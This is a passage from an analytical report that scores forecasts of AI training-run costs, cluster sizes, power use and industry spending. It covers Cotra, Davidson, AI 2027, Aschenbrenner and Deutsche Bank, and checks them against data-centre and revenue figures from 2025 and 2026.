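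Davidson also allowed a higher maximum cost for one run than Cotra had. His median date was 2043, compared with 2053 for her method with the same computing requirements. The higher ceiling does not account for all ten years of the difference, because he also included AI speeding up research and the possibility of running huge numbers of AI systems at once.

A simpler version of his calculation, without automation, shows the effect of the ceiling. The largest run's effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing, grows fivefold a year at first, then 2.5-fold once developers can no longer give a larger share of the world's AI chips to one run. If the gap between the 20% system and the 100% system is ten-thousandfold, crossing it takes about eight years, compared with less than six if developers never hit the limit.

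That limit still looks distant. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated the world's stock of AI chips in early 2025 at 10 million H100-equivalents. Training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which that entire stock could have supplied in about one day.

*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* reruns Davidson's model with newer data from Epoch AI. Training spending grows about 2.5-fold a year and training compute four- to fivefold. The author doubts that anyone could sustain this growth beyond about 2030, when each leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for training sites and roughly as much again to serve customers, so the rerun slows the growth of computing from 2025. Even so, its central date for full automation is 2027 or 2028, compared with 2040 in the original. About half of the change comes from faster growth in computing and algorithms, and the rest from a higher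 estimate of how much AI research 2024 systems could already do.

In this scenario, the leading developers of 2027 train their models in data centres that cost about $10 billion to build. The largest sites probably already cost more than that by the end of 2025. The post's author conceded in a comment that the data centres would very likely cost more, but noted that GPT-4.5 cost only about $400 million to train, by Epoch AI's estimate, out of the $7 billion OpenAI spent on computing in 2024. The author had imagined a training run using closer to half of a company's computing budget than 5%.

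The lower share makes a run look more affordable, but the company still has to fund the other 95% of its computing budget. Cotra's figure for 2040 has the same problem. With her multiplier of two to ten, a $100 billion run would be part of a project costing $200 billion to $1 trillion. If the run took 5% of the company's computing budget, that budget would be $2 trillion.

### A company budget in AI 2027

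Dean's forecast supports *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over most AI research within three years. Dean starts with the number of chips factories can produce, estimates how many the leading AI company would get, and divides that company's computing among different uses. The spending figure is therefore one company's annual budget for all its computing. Dean gives different values for it in two places.

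| Year | Dean's breakdown of computing use | Dean's financial projection | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5.4 billion | $6 billion | About $7 billion |
| 2025 | $12.5 billion | $16 billion | About $17 billion |
| 2026 | $30 billion | $40 billion | $50 billion planned |
| 2027 | $120 billion | $100 billion | Not yet known |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the planned $50 billion figure in testimony and said it would be triple the 2025 figure. Dean's budgets were therefore too low for 2026, even though many readers thought the scenario's pace was extreme. Anthropic started from a much smaller base but was spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI.

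Dean's forecast for training runs was wrong in the opposite direction: it was too high. It gives them 40% of the company's computing in each year from 2024 to 2026, or about $2.2 billion in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs that year. Some of the gap may be runs that never led to a released model. But the runs Dean describes for 2024 make up only about half of the 40%. They would occupy 100,000 H100s for six and a half months, while the full 40% would occupy them for a year.

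The gap widens as the budget grows. In Dean's scenario, the leading company uses 36% of its computing to train a fictional model, Agent-2, from April 2026 to March 2027. At Dean's spending figures, that run would cost roughly $15 billion. OpenAI's actual runs are almost certainly much cheaper. If half of its $50 billion went to R&D, and final runs took 9.6% of R&D spending as they did in 2024, those runs would cost $2.4 billion in total.

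The sixfold error matters less to the scenario than its size suggests. In Dean's forecast for 2027, the company shifts its computing from training to experiments, whose share rises from 6% in 2026 to 35% by the end of 2027. The speed of research then depends far more on the whole budget than on the price of one run. Dean calls the split among uses a best guess and "not an informed forecast".

### Who decides how much to spend?

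Astral Codex Ten says Cotra and Davidson got spending "pretty close" and more or less predicted the boom in giant data centres. But the article defines willingness to spend as money for chips and data centres, whereas Cotra forecast the cost of a training run. The praise is fair for the general direction but less fair for her number, which was twice the highest published cost in 2025. Both forecasters did much worse on algorithms, assuming gains of about 30% a year when the real figure was closer to 200%.

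A more basic objection is that Cotra chose the spending path largely by judgement. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* argues that the path combines many assumptions and so could be wrong in many ways. It also treats a clear incentive to build a transformative model as an upper bound rather than a median case, since companies may not see one. Cotra's own ranges allow anything from $10 billion to $250 billion for the 2040 run, which is $100 billion to $500 billion divided by a multiplier of two to ten. The two ends imply dates about five years apart.

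Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) calculates AI spending from the returns that investors could expect, rather than taking it as an input. In the model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware and research so as to make people as well off as possible over time. The planner invests more in AI today if automation is expected to raise future output a lot. The resulting spending is a share of world output, not the cost of a training run.

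This approach removes one judgement but depends on others, such as how much computing power full automation requires. It also describes what would be worth investing if someone could foresee the returns and direct the world's savings to match. A real developer has to persuade lenders who may not believe the forecast, so actual investment could stay far below that level for years without proving the economics wrong.

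Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer beliefs from spending, rather than the reverse. The five largest American technology companies made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were about double that. The companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits rise to match, so they presumably expect a boom. Wachter and Wachter choose the size of that boom to fit the increase in investment projected through 2027. Their method uses what companies do with their own money as evidence, instead of a forecaster's intuition. But it can't independently predict the spending it starts from, and the companies may be wrong about the boom.

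| Model | What the money pays for | How the forecaster set it |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | One training run | Company resources, then a cap of 1% of GDP |
| Davidson, 2023 | One training run | Rising investment, helped by growth from automation |
| GATE, 2025 | AI investment as part of world output | Whatever investment the expected returns justify |
| AI 2027, 2025 | One company's computing for a year | Chip supply and the company's share of it |

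A cap of 1% of GDP is much looser if it limits the cost of a single training run than if it limits companies' total investment. Five companies invested $380 billion in 2025, about 1.2% of American GDP, although not all of it went to AI. Grok 4's training run cost less than 0.002% of GDP.

### A run with government money

A government could make larger training runs possible by paying for the computing itself or by pooling what private companies already own. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate what such an American project could achieve, without predicting or recommending one. Annual spending peaked at 0.4% of GDP for the Manhattan Project, or about $122 billion at today's GDP, and at 0.8% for NASA during Apollo, or about $244 billion. Cotra's eventual cap would allow a single training run to cost a larger share of GDP than NASA spent in its peak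 year.

Berg and Ho assume three years of Apollo-level investment. They deduct a fifth for costs other than hardware, assume chips improve by 30% a year, and run them for 100 days at 40% utilisation, which gives 1.2e29 FLOP. A separate estimate, based on Nvidia's sales, is 27 million H100-equivalents and 3e29 FLOP. They conclude that a run of 2e29 FLOP, the size Epoch AI had earlier thought feasible by the end of the decade, would be possible by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

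The three years of investment in the cluster would total $732 billion. A 100-day training run on it would cost about $45 billion, assuming the same ratio of running cost to purchase price as at a typical one-gigawatt site.

Much of the gain would come from pooling the country's computing. Even with no extra money, pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring the date forward by about a year, which matches the delay formula when compute grows fourfold annually. Extra money may matter less than it did when Berg and Ho wrote, since the five technology companies' planned investment for 2026 is about three times NASA's share at the Apollo peak.

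They estimate that the cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts and think the United States could supply it, partly by giving the project priority over other buyers of power equipment. That figure is probably too low, because they apply the same 40% utilisation to electricity as to arithmetic, and chips that are waiting for data still draw power. With equipment at 71% of full load, as in Epoch AI's later cost estimates, the cluster would draw about 13 gigawatts. OpenAI alone expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, but it would have to stop serving customers to use all of that for one run.

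More spending can't remove every delay. Developers test new methods on smaller runs before they commit to a very large one, which takes time. Berg and Ho suspect this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. A war over Taiwan could create the political will for a national project but also cut off its supply of chips.

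## Trillion-dollar cluster scenarios and their milestones

Even a $732 billion national cluster would be smaller than the one Leopold Aschenbrenner expected companies to have by 2030. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he forecast the chips, power and cost of the largest training cluster for every second year. His figures for 2024 and 2026 were about right for the largest single sites, but there is no public evidence that a developer has trained one model on a whole site of the 2026 size. No site now under construction will reach the power he forecast for 2028.

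### Tenfold every two years

Aschenbrenner began with the cluster on which OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Outside estimates put it at about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. An H100 is two to three times as fast, so he counted the cluster as roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Training compute for frontier models had been growing by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) a year. At that rate it grows tenfold in two years, so each row of his table describes a cluster ten times as large as the one before.

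| Year | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost | Comparable power use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | $500 million | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Billions | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 gigawatt | Tens of billions | The Hoover Dam's output |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 gigawatts | Hundreds of billions | A small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 gigawatts | Over $1 trillion | Over 20% of US electricity |

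He reached the $500 million in two ways. Renting 25,000 A100s at $1 an hour for two to three years costs about that much. So does buying a cluster of 10,000 H100s, if the chips cost $25,000 each and account for half the total. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's cluster at $800 million. For later years, he assumed that a dollar would buy about 35% more computing each year. He allowed one kilowatt of power per H100-equivalent, somewhat less than the 1.4 kilowatts that an H100 needed at the time with cooling and networking.

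These figures are all prices of clusters. Aschenbrenner thought it was a mistake to say GPT-4 cost $100 million, because he cared about the price of building the whole cluster. Using a trillion-dollar cluster for 90 days would cost about $55 billion, if the ratio of the cost of use to the price of building were the same as for a typical one-gigawatt site.

The figures in the 2030 row are somewhat inconsistent. At 35% improvement a year, computing would become eleven times cheaper over eight years, so a cluster 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would cost about $450 billion, not $1 trillion. Aschenbrenner called the numbers very rough and expected the need for new power plants to raise the price.

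A bigger problem is that $1 trillion for 100 gigawatts is only $10 billion per gigawatt, whereas a typical site now costs $38 billion per gigawatt and one with Nvidia's next chips may cost $47 billion. At those prices, a trillion-dollar cluster would have 21 to 26 gigawatts, far short of his forecast, and 100 gigawatts would cost around $4 trillion.

### Two Stargates and a $7 trillion plan

Aschenbrenner cited other plans of the time as signs that his trend had already begun. In March 2024 the press had reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were working on Stargate, a $100 billion supercomputer for 2028. Something close to it may exist by then. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that is $86 billion of capacity, which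 Microsoft and OpenAI share.

Sam Altman was also reportedly in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to expand the world's supply of AI computing. Many people mocked the number, but Aschenbrenner found it less crazy because he expected worldwide AI investment to roughly double every year, from $150 billion in 2024 to about $8 trillion in 2030. Altman's figure can't be scored as a cluster forecast because it was for the whole supply of computing, and Aschenbrenner gives no date for it.

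In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX reused the name Stargate for a plan to invest $500 billion over four years. That is enough for a cluster in Aschenbrenner's 2028 row, but the partners spread it over many sites. By September 2025 they had planned 7 gigawatts of capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025).

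The same article attributed 5.5 gigawatts to the first site alone, in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that Abilene had only about 0.1 gigawatts running that month. The whole campus was designed for 1.2 gigawatts, so the 5.5 gigawatts must have covered several sites, most of which were still empty land or under construction.

Abilene had cost an estimated $31.2 billion by November 2026, about 6% of the $500 billion planned for Stargate. Other Stargate sites are under construction. The site in Shackelford County, Texas, received a permit in November for 2.6 gigawatts of gas engines, as Thomas (2026) reports in *Texas Clears the Way*. The site's first permit had covered less than half the power the campus needs, even though construction was well advanced.

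### The 2024 row

xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis reached 100,000 H100-equivalents at the start of September 2024, in Epoch AI's record of the largest sites. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip it would have drawn about 140 megawatts, and the largest training systems of that year cost $4 billion to $5 billion. Aschenbrenner was right about all three quantities, to the precision he gave.

He deserves only modest credit for it, because half the year had passed when he published. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, so work had probably started before the essay came out. The 2026 row is a much better test.

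### The 2026 row

The table lists the five sites with the most computing power in late November 2026, using Epoch AI data drawn from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The power figures cover only the computing equipment. The costs of Colossus 2, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta assume $38 billion per gigawatt.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost |
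|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 1,246 megawatts | $47 billion |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 megawatts | $31 billion |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 megawatts | $39 billion |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 megawatts | $26 billion |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 megawatts | $24 billion |

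Aschenbrenner's forecast for chips was accurate to within about two months. His curve, if started in August 2022, reaches one million H100-equivalents in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site passed that number in mid-June. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates for the largest sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth. Even if Colossus 2 were smaller than the latest estimate by that factor, it would have more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

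His one gigawatt included cooling and other overheads, so it should be compared with a site's total power. Epoch AI normally adds 20% for overheads at sites owned by the big cloud companies and 40% at other sites. That gives about 1.7 gigawatts for Colossus 2 and 1.2 for New Carlisle, and Epoch AI (2026) also expected 1.2 for Abilene. Three sites have therefore reached his figure. Epoch AI had expected five to pass a gigawatt of total power during 2026, but by this method Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta are still at about 0.8. His allowance of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent was a little low, since Colossus 2 and Abilene use about 1.2 kilowatts.

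All five sites cost tens of billions of dollars, as he forecast, though a range that wide is hard to miss.

He was also right about the speed of growth. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, close to the 3.2-fold he forecast. The match is partly luck, because the trend rests on ten observations. When the researchers varied the data within their error ranges, most estimates of annual growth fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold.

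Announcements were an unreliable guide to these dates. In January 2026 Elon Musk said Colossus 2 was operational and called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 239 megawatts of power for computing that month. The site took about five more months to approach a gigawatt.

Aschenbrenner was forecasting training clusters, however, and not every data centre is one. Colossus 2 has several buildings and at least three companies use it, so its chips probably aren't all used to train one model. Abilene is a better candidate, because OpenAI is its only user and Epoch AI expects it to host OpenAI's largest cluster. But by September, Oracle had confirmed delivery of only six of Abilene's eight buildings, with about 764,000 H100-equivalents. The operating date of the last two is estimated from satellite images.

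If OpenAI used all of Abilene for one run, the site could supply in ten days the 246 million H100-hours that went into Grok 4. A site has met the forecast, but we can't determine whether a training cluster has.

### Two reviews of the essay

An audit published a year after Aschenbrenner's essay checked its forecasts against public data up to June 2025, including company statements and analysts' counts. The auditor converted each forecast into a checkpoint for mid-2025, such as 300,000 H100-equivalents for the largest cluster and $300 billion for worldwide investment. Investment, chip production and electricity use were roughly on schedule, but AI revenue was some months late. The largest training jobs the auditor could verify used 100,000 to 150,000 chips, a third to a half of the checkpoint.

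The auditor was right to separate the largest job from the industry's total, but was more generous to the forecast elsewhere. To judge electricity use, the auditor counted power that companies had contracted for but weren't yet using. When one of Meta's models fell well below the forecast for training compute, the auditor suggested replacing the usual six operations per parameter per token with 12 to 36, which would bring almost any model that fell short closer to the forecast.

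Whether clusters kept to Aschenbrenner's schedule also depends on what counts as a cluster. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) estimates that the Indiana site had 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, exactly on schedule. By September, Colossus 1 had roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 of the faster GB200s, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents in total. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues considered it the largest single coherent cluster in full operation, excluding Google's. Aschenbrenner's curve gives about 350,000 for that month, so by that definition the largest training cluster was perhaps three months late.

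*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) checks the essay's dated predictions one by one against evidence up to May 2026. It concludes that most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track, while most of those about politics were not. For example, power became the main constraint, and lead times for large gas turbines reached six years. But the American government did not take over the AI companies, and it loosened export controls that Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten.

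The review's explanation is that forecasters can extend a regular trend, such as the growth of computing, but have none to extend for elections and alliances. This is plausible for the years up to 2026 but less reassuring for 2028, because the largest sites now need permits for power plants and transmission lines, and granting them is a political decision. Thomas reports that the governor-elect of Texas promised during the campaign to pause all data centre permits.

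*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* doesn't check the cluster table row by row, and it accepts plans as support for a forecast. For example, it cites the 7.5 gigawatts planned for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, but Epoch AI expects the part of the site it can foresee to reach 1.6 gigawatts of computing power in 2028.

### What 2028 would take

One planned project is as large as the cluster in Aschenbrenner's 2028 row. Bloomberg's *SoftBank's Son Says Ohio Data Center to Be $500 Billion Project* (2026) reported in March that SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, said the company would put $500 billion into a single 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio. In August, OpenAI agreed to take about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there (OpenAI, 2026). The campus, PORTS-Pike, is on the grounds of a former uranium plant. The Wall Street Journal expects it to hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia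 chips, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026).

The campus matches the forecast in size but not in timing, since only 0.8 gigawatts should open in 2028 and construction will continue through 2032. According to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026), the developer must first get approval from Ohio's siting board for a gas plant of up to 2 gigawatts, which it wants to start building in early 2027 and bring online in stages from the third quarter of 2028. The full campus would need 9.2 gigawatts of gas power and about 50 miles of new high-voltage line.

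Nvidia has promised to cover up to $105 billion of the owners' losses on the first 4.25 gigawatts if OpenAI stops paying. The guarantee makes the project easier to finance, but it doesn't oblige anyone to build all of it. On 18 November, Pike County (2026) was still asking residents to comment on proposed terms before reaching a final agreement. The terms allow up to 17 buildings, and the annual payments in place of property tax apply only to those the developer completes.

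A builder would already need to be working on nearly all of a 10-gigawatt site to have it running by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is about the time left. But the sites it has tracked were much smaller than 10 gigawatts. New Carlisle took 25 months from the first land clearing to reach 0.9 gigawatts of computing power, and Abilene took 29 months to reach 0.8.

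SpaceX's Colossus 2 has grown fastest, adding about one gigawatt in the 13 months to November 2026. A cluster with 10 gigawatts of total power would have roughly 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, so a builder starting today would have to add capacity about four times as fast as SpaceX did.

Epoch AI's ranking of planned sites includes only projects that have begun construction and have a significant chance of completion. The largest, Fairwater Wisconsin, would use about 2.7 gigawatts, including cooling. Aschenbrenner's forecast of 10 gigawatts for 2028 will therefore almost certainly be too high, by a factor of nearly four. If PORTS-Pike keeps to its schedule, it will reach 10 gigawatts in 2032, four years later than he forecast.

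The chip forecast is less far off, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI projected that Hyperion would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. At the same efficiency, 10 million H100-equivalents would need about 4.5 gigawatts for computing. That is roughly the size of the Nvidia-backed first part of PORTS-Pike and twice the size of Fairwater Wisconsin. Extending the 3.3-fold annual growth gives 10 million by mid-2028, though no known project is that big.

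Projections for individual sites also change quickly. Epoch AI had expected a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to rival Hyperion, but its *AI data centers updates* (2026) records that the estimate for the site fell from 3.7 million to 2.3 million in October.

The cost forecast of "hundreds of billions" of dollars is the most likely to be met. Fairwater Wisconsin's 2,263 megawatts would cost $86 billion at today's typical price and $106 billion at the price Foxconn expects for sites with Vera Rubin chips. The higher figure would meet the forecast only if "hundreds of billions" can mean just over $100 billion.

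### One site or several linked ones

The five sites with the largest planned sizes on Epoch AI's list would together have 9.1 gigawatts of power for computing by 2028, enough to meet Aschenbrenner's forecast once cooling is included. They belong to Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and SpaceX, so no developer could easily use them all for one model.

Some observers take this spread as evidence that nobody is planning a single giant training run. They argue that a developer planning one would want the chips in one place, so that it could use any training method. Instead, OpenAI and its partners have mostly chosen sites of one or two gigawatts, and much of that capacity will serve customers or run smaller experiments.

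A single run can, however, use several sites. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains its own copy of the model on different text. After each batch, the sites exchange their corrections to the parameters and average them, so the copies stay identical. For a very large model, the corrections might total 80 terabytes. Sending that in 2.7 seconds, about the length of one training step, takes 240 terabits per second. A pair of optical fibres can carry 30 to 70 terabits per second, so four to eight pairs would be enough, or several times more if the corrections need higher precision. Long-distance cables can contain hundreds of pairs. Reinforcement learning is even easier to divide, because distant sites can generate attempts at tasks without constantly exchanging corrections.

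Google has gone furthest with training across campuses. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* lists Google's groups of campuses around Omaha and Columbus as the two largest AI sites, and calls training across buildings and campuses a growing focus for the industry. Epoch AI is more cautious, describing multi-campus networks as uncommon and demonstrated only below frontier scale.

The spread of sites is weak evidence about anyone's training plans, because builders would probably have spread out anyway to find enough power. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that finding 10 gigawatts of power was already harder than finding the money. A company that can get one gigawatt in Texas and two in Wisconsin will take both, whatever it plans to use them for.

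A giant campus would not prove that its owner planned a giant training run. OpenAI will fill PORTS-Pike in stages over several years, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects OpenAI to replace the chips repeatedly as new generations appear. By the time the last buildings open, the first ones could contain much older hardware, which would make it awkward to train one model across the whole campus.

In late 2025 Epoch AI calculated that, if the trend continued, the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 should have only 1.8 million when SpaceX finishes it in 2027. To stay on the trend, a developer would have to link several sites or wait for a site the size of Hyperion.

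## Predictions that revenue or capital would cap spending

Linking several gigawatt sites for one run would get round the shortage of power, but someone would still have to pay for them all. Since 2018 a number of analysts have predicted that the money would run out, usually by the same arithmetic. If costs grow faster than the income that pays for them, they take a larger share of it every year and eventually exceed it:

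years until costs equal income = log(income ÷ cost today) ÷ log(cost growth ÷ income growth)

The predicted limit depends on whose income the forecaster compares with training costs. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4 onwards while the American economy grew 3% a year, a single run would cost more than US annual GDP by about 2038. But for a company that triples its revenue every year, the same costs would take up a shrinking share of revenue, so the formula gives no limit.

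### Trends too fast to last

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), a guest post for the forecasting project AI Impacts, made an early version of the argument. OpenAI had just reported that the computing used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every three and a half months. Carey calculated that the cost of these experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, even with cheaper chips. He concluded that, unless AI reshaped the economy, the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, depending on how much anyone would spend and how fast computing got cheaper.

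The trend ended within the predicted time, but not because anyone ran out of money. At the slower of Carey's two rates, the cost of an experiment would have grown from $10 million in 2018 to $1 trillion by July 2025. Grok 4, released that month, cost about $500 million. Spending had already fallen behind the trend by 2020, when GPT-3 cost only about $2 million, although the big technology companies could easily have paid for something larger.

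Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the projection for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They calculated that if the old trend continued, the largest model would cost more than the Apollo programme by October 2024 and more than American GDP by 2026. They expected growth to slow within a few years because of the expense, the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of making so many chips work together. They advised policymakers to pay more attention to talent and efficient algorithms.

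The paper was right that the pace could not continue, but anyone who took it to mean that computing power was nearly finished as a source of progress would have been badly wrong. Extending a trend until it becomes absurd proves that growth must slow, but not whether it will stop or settle at a slower rate that companies can afford. So far it has settled at a slower rate, with the computing used to train frontier language models growing about fivefold a year since 2020.

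### Who will buy all this?

Later versions compared spending with the AI industry's revenue instead of GDP. In *AI's $600B Question*, David Cahn (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, started with Nvidia's expected sales of $150 billion a year and doubled them, because chips are about half the cost of a data centre. He doubled the result again so that whoever used the chips could earn a 50% margin. This meant the industry needed $600 billion of revenue, but he could find perhaps $100 billion, even with generous guesses for the largest companies.

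Cahn gave no date for spending to stop. He expected many investors to lose money but thought AI would be worth building anyway. His calculation also compares one year's chip purchases with one year's revenue, although the chips will generate revenue for several years. Spread over five years, $600 billion is $120 billion a year, not far above the revenue he found, but each new year of purchases adds another $120 billion.

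Spending has continued. The five largest American buyers spent $226 billion on capital investments in 2024 and planned to spend about $750 billion, more than three times as much, in 2026.

The consultancy Bain estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short, according to *The AI boom is unsustainable unless tech spending goes ‘parabolic’* (Edwards, 2025). Bain assumed that companies would invest about $500 billion a year in data centres and that a sustainable ratio was four dollars of revenue for each dollar invested. The five companies passed that level of investment four years early. At Bain's ratio, investment of $750 billion a year would require $3 trillion of revenue, so the gap has probably widened, but it is too early to score the 2030 forecast.

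The same article reported a separate warning from Deutsche Bank, whose analysts wrote in September 2025 that AI investment was helping to keep the United States out of recession. They said it could continue to do so only if spending stayed "parabolic", which they thought highly unlikely. The bank was right that such growth can't last forever, but its warning came too early. The five companies' spending grew by about two thirds in 2025 and then roughly doubled in 2026.

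The economist Servaas Storm made the stronger claim that four factors would end the AI spending spree "rather sooner than later", but he gave no date against which to check it.

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) is more useful because it specifies what would slow down and why. Nesov argued that growing budgets couldn't sustain the pace of pre-training beyond about 2029 unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Otherwise, training runs would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper, and repeating the growth of the 2020s would take until about 2050.

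The wait is that long because much of the recent growth came from larger budgets. If chips improve by 1.3 to 1.49 times a year, a developer with a fixed budget needs 17 to 26 years to train a model a thousand times larger. At fivefold annual growth, it takes a little over four years. The forecast isn't due yet, and its condition will make it hard to score because Nesov didn't say how much revenue would count as a transformative success.

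### Deutsche Bank's $900 billion run

In October 2026 Deutsche Bank's research institute estimated that the hardware to train a model with human-level general intelligence would cost about $900 billion, which sounds like the largest training cost anyone has forecast. The estimate is the bank's own, according to 新浪网's *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. The analysts assumed that the model would need 1e30 FLOP, about 2,000 times as much as Grok 4. The cost is for finishing the run in four months with Nvidia's current Vera Rubin chips, which would take about 7.8 million of them and 26 gigawatts of power.

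So the $900 billion is capital. Using that much equipment for four months would cost about $66 billion, at the ratio for a typical one-gigawatt site. The bank's capital estimate may be slightly low, since it comes to $35 billion per gigawatt, and Foxconn's figure for sites with the same chips is up to $47 billion. The estimate also implies that each chip performs about 1.2e16 useful operations per second. That is 35% of the top training speed Nvidia advertises for Rubin, which the chips reach only with four-bit numbers, a very coarse format for training a model this large.

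The bank forecasts that if chips and power equipment keep getting better and cheaper, the hardware will cost about $200 billion in 2030 and the run about $20 billion. The drop from $900 billion requires prices to improve about 1.5-fold a year, close to the 1.49 that Epoch AI has measured for chips since 2023. Both 2030 figures fit the forecasts based on past cost growth, which are about $200 billion for the largest cluster and, starting from Grok 4, $30 billion for the run.

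The bank did not present any of this as a ceiling. It named grid connections, equipment deliveries and finance as bottlenecks, with some transformers taking three years to arrive, and said that its basic case for investing in AI didn't depend on superintelligence. Still, its industry-wide figures imply a sharp slowdown. The five large buyers were on course to spend close to $800 billion in 2026 and might spend more than $1 trillion a year by about 2030. If they only just pass $1 trillion, their spending will have grown by about 6% a year, and the $200 billion cluster would take up the average buyer's entire investment budget for a year.

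### How much revenue would a run need?

In 2025, Epoch AI argued instead that AI companies' revenue could pay for the very large runs expected by 2030 if it kept roughly tripling every year. This is also an extrapolation, and it too leads to an absurd result. At that rate, OpenAI's revenue would grow from $13 billion in 2025 to $353 billion in 2028 and $3.2 trillion in 2030, about a tenth of American GDP.

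So far, revenue has grown even faster than the tripling each year that the argument requires. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, gives Anthropic's revenue as $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. Growth slowed from 2.5-fold in the second quarter to 1.45-fold in the third, but even the slower rate amounts to more than fourfold a year. Williams considers the reason for the slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances, because demand for products such as its coding assistant, Claude Code, may be close to saturation.

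To find out what revenue a run requires, one can work backwards from its cost:

revenue needed = cost of the run ÷ (run's share of R&D compute × R&D compute's share of revenue)

Anthropic's computing expense equaled 57% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If about half of that went to R&D, R&D compute equaled a little under 30% of revenue. The share of R&D compute that goes to a single training run is harder to estimate. All of OpenAI's final training runs together used about 10% of its R&D compute in 2024, and the largest model's run may have used less than half of that.

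| Run's share of R&D compute | R&D compute's share of revenue | Revenue for a $10 billion run | Revenue for a $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 30% | $830 billion | $8.3 trillion |
| 10% | 30% | $330 billion | $3.3 trillion |
| 20% | 30% | $170 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| 20% | 50% | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| 40% | 50% | $50 billion | $500 billion |

In the second row, a single run uses the whole share that OpenAI spent on final runs. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67 billion a year, and it would have to grow fivefold to support a $10 billion run at that share. That would take until early 2028 if revenue triples each year and until late 2028 if it doubles. The company could not afford a $100 billion run until early 2030 at the faster rate or spring 2032 at the slower one, when its revenue would equal 11% of today's American GDP.

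The last row describes a company that commits a far larger share of its resources to a single model than any company is known to have done. Anthropic's revenue is already high enough for a $10 billion run at that share. The date of such a run therefore depends as much on a developer's willingness to concentrate its computing as on its revenue, and an analyst who knew future revenue exactly could still get the date wrong by years.

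Outside capital also brings the date forward, because investors can pay for R&D before customers do. They did so in 2025. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Anthropic spent about 90% of its revenue that year on R&D compute alone. Suppose the company raised $60 billion from its stock market listing and spent it all on R&D compute in one year. A $10 billion training run that takes 10% of R&D compute spending requires a total of $100 billion, so revenue would have to cover the remaining $40 billion. If Anthropic spent 30% of its revenue on R&D compute, it would need annual sales of $133 billion. With revenue tripling each year, it could afford the run around April 2027, about ten months sooner than without the $60 billion.

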